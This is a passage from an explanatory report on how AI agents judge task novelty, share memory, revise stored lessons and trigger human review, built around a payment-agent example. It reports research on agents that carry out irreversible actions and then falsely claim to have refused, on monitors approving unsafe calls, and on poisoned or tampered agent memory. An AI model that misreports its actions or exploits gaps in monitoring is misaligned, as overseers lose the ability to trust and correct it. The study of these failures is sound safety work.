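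People still have to define the harms before the gate can count them. Yu and colleagues used five categories, but open-ended work can produce a harm outside any such list. *SciTrace* (2026) reports a related limit for scientific agents. A check of the whole trajectory caught nearly four-fifths of the unsafe runs in which a monitor had approved every call. The check caught fewer in information science, possibly because data leaks look different from the laboratory sequences it was designed to catch.

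Changes to the agent itself can also create new combinations. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) studies updates to memory, prompts, skills and tools that are safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose the payment agent gains a skill that saves account details from invoices, and later a note that it can pay into saved accounts without a phone call. Each works well alone, but together they let the agent save a thief's account details from an invoice and pay into that account without a phone call. With 20 updates, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test.

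### What handed-over tasks leave out of the record

An agent doesn't find out how it would have done on tasks it declined or handed over. Suppose it completes 60 simple foreign payments, 59 of them correctly, and hands 40 harder ones to an accountant. Its record shows a success rate of 98%. If it would have got only 28 of the harder payments right, a company that trusted the record and stopped the handovers would see the agent's failure rate rise from about 2% to 13%.

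The gap can also keep an agent too cautious. If it hands over every case involving a changed bank account, its record never grows beyond the first two, and its estimated success rate stays at 50% however much the model improves.

The company could have the agent prepare, but not send, each payment it hands over to the accountant, then compare its version with the accountant's. This would fill much of the gap for payments, because someone can check the recipient and amount in advance. It would help less with negotiating a late fee, where the result depends on how the supplier responds.

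Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by using runs recorded without a gate, which show what happened after the point where a gate would have stopped the agent. Testing a gate on these recordings is accurate only if the gate does nothing until it stops the run. A gate that issues warnings would change the agent's later actions, so testing it requires new runs. A company could record runs without a gate in a simulation, but it couldn't responsibly do so with real $5 million transfers.

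### Starting with an empty memory

An agent with no stored tasks has no nearest case, so every task counts as new. Laplace's rule starts with an error probability of 1/2, so a $5 review is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than $10. The agent needs nine clean attempts before it should act alone on a task where an error costs $50, and 999 where an error costs $5,000. A company pays for this learning period once if the agent's job is narrow, but in open-ended work every new kind of task can start another one.

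Agents can shorten it by pooling their experience. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, describe agents that keep local details to themselves and share general procedures. For example, the location of a kettle stays local, while the procedure of filling something before heating it can go into the shared memory. The system adds up the evidence for each procedure across agents and shares it only if a cautious estimate of its success rate, the Wilson lower bound, is high enough. When all s attempts support a procedure, the bound is

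s/(s + z²),

where z sets the level of caution. With z at 1.645, a common choice, three successes out of three give 0.53 and 40 out of 40 give 0.94. Liao and colleagues report higher success than with separate memories, including on household layouts that the agents hadn't seen.

The payment agent would learn from shared experience how companies usually pay contractors, but not that this company was fined over the missing tax form. The bound may also be too generous if all the agents use the same model, since they could share a blind spot. Keeping separate novelty scores for the agent's own history and the shared memory would be safer.

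### Wrong lessons that look like experience

A mistaken lesson can make later mistakes look like routine work. Suppose the agent stores this rule after the June payment: "A changed account is fine if the amount matches the purchase order." A thief sends an altered invoice. The agent retrieves the rule, pays, and counts the bank's confirmation as a success. If the rule began with one success and four such payments go out before the supplier complains, its score under Laplace's rule rises from 67% to 86%. The stored payments also make the next one look more familiar.

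In October 2026, Huang and Ma, in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, published a method called RIKA that checks stored lessons against later tasks. They first measured how often existing memory systems keep harmful entries. They froze each memory partway through a series of tasks, removed one entry at a time, and compared the agent's scores on later tasks with and without it. An entry counted as harmful if the 95% confidence interval for its effect was entirely below zero. These were the shares of harmful entries:

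| Memory system | Database questions | Cohort studies | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 11.7% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| ACE | 20.2% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| SkillOpt | 25.9% | 26.1% | 28.0% |
| Trace2Skill | 32.7% | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| RIKA, accepting every claim at once | 22.1% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| RIKA | 3.7% | 6.2% | 5.7% |

With this test, about 2.5% of entries that had no effect would count as harmful by chance, so RIKA's figures are close to the lowest the test could show.

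RIKA splits each lesson into separate claims. If the results of a task directly establish a claim, the agent can use it straight away. "The bank accepted the transfer on 9 June" would be one example. A generalisation, such as "this supplier's account changes are genuine", has to wait. After each batch of tasks, usually five, the system updates its evidence:

new evidence = old evidence + supporting tasks − opposing tasks.

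The agent can use a generalisation once its evidence reaches three. If later tasks contradict it and its evidence drops below three, the system withdraws it. If the evidence stays below three for three batches in a row, the system deletes it.

RIKA had the highest average score with each of the four models tested, across six series of tasks that included poker and sales forecasting. But it was best in only 14 of the 24 combinations of model and series.

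The deletion rule could be costly for a payment agent. It deletes a generalisation first seen in one task unless two more tasks support it by the end of the third batch, within 15 tasks at most. A company that pays 50 suppliers a week would reach that point in about two working days. The agent would probably lose a lesson from a single near miss, unless the system treated the accountant's instruction as direct evidence. Lessons about costly errors would again need an exemption.

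RIKA also relies on accurate feedback. If the bank confirms three payments to a thief, the system could count the confirmations as support for the mistaken rule, and an agent that never phones the supplier won't find the evidence against it. Huang and Ma note that their tests don't show the method is safe in high-stakes domains such as medicine, law or finance.

Anyone who can tamper with an agent's memory can corrupt both estimates, making a new task look routine or a dangerous one look harmless.

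### What general knowledge and fixed rules leave uncovered

A model's training can fill some of these gaps. An agent that has never handled payroll can recognise that paying wages late is serious. It may also know that paying a firm under sanctions can be illegal, but this knowledge only helps if the agent checks who owns the supplier. Like shared memory, general knowledge doesn't cover the company's private history.

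Recognising a danger also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop, as the *SEAM* tests showed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents carried out irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) also examines the gap between a model's safety judgements and its actions. Software outside the model therefore has to enforce the decision.

Fixed rules can trigger a review without an estimate of novelty. *Revisable by Design* sorts actions by whether anyone can reverse their effects at a reasonable cost. Software can check this before an action runs, so a company could hold every irreversible action for approval, even in kinds of task that nobody had foreseen.

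This would hold far too many payments, though. The company can't take back even an ordinary supplier payment without someone else's help, so an accountant would have to approve all 50 each week. At five minutes each, that is more than four hours of work. The company would probably exempt routine payments, but it would then need a way to decide which payments are routine, which again requires judging whether a payment is new.

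Reversibility can also depend on the situation. Kang and colleagues therefore give some actions a reversibility score above zero only while a stated condition holds. For instance, a transfer might count as reversible until the bank's cut-off for recalling it. This approach works only if someone thought of the condition and the software can check it.

A task can still get past both safeguards if every step is reversible and the danger depends on private information. Suppose an agent manages a company's cash and moves 30 suppliers from 30-day to 60-day payment terms. It can undo each change, and longer terms are common enough that the model doesn't classify them as unusual. But the finance director had promised one of the suppliers, a packaging firm, over the phone that it would be paid promptly, and the firm stops deliveries before anyone notices the change. The agent could have learned about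 the promise only by asking.
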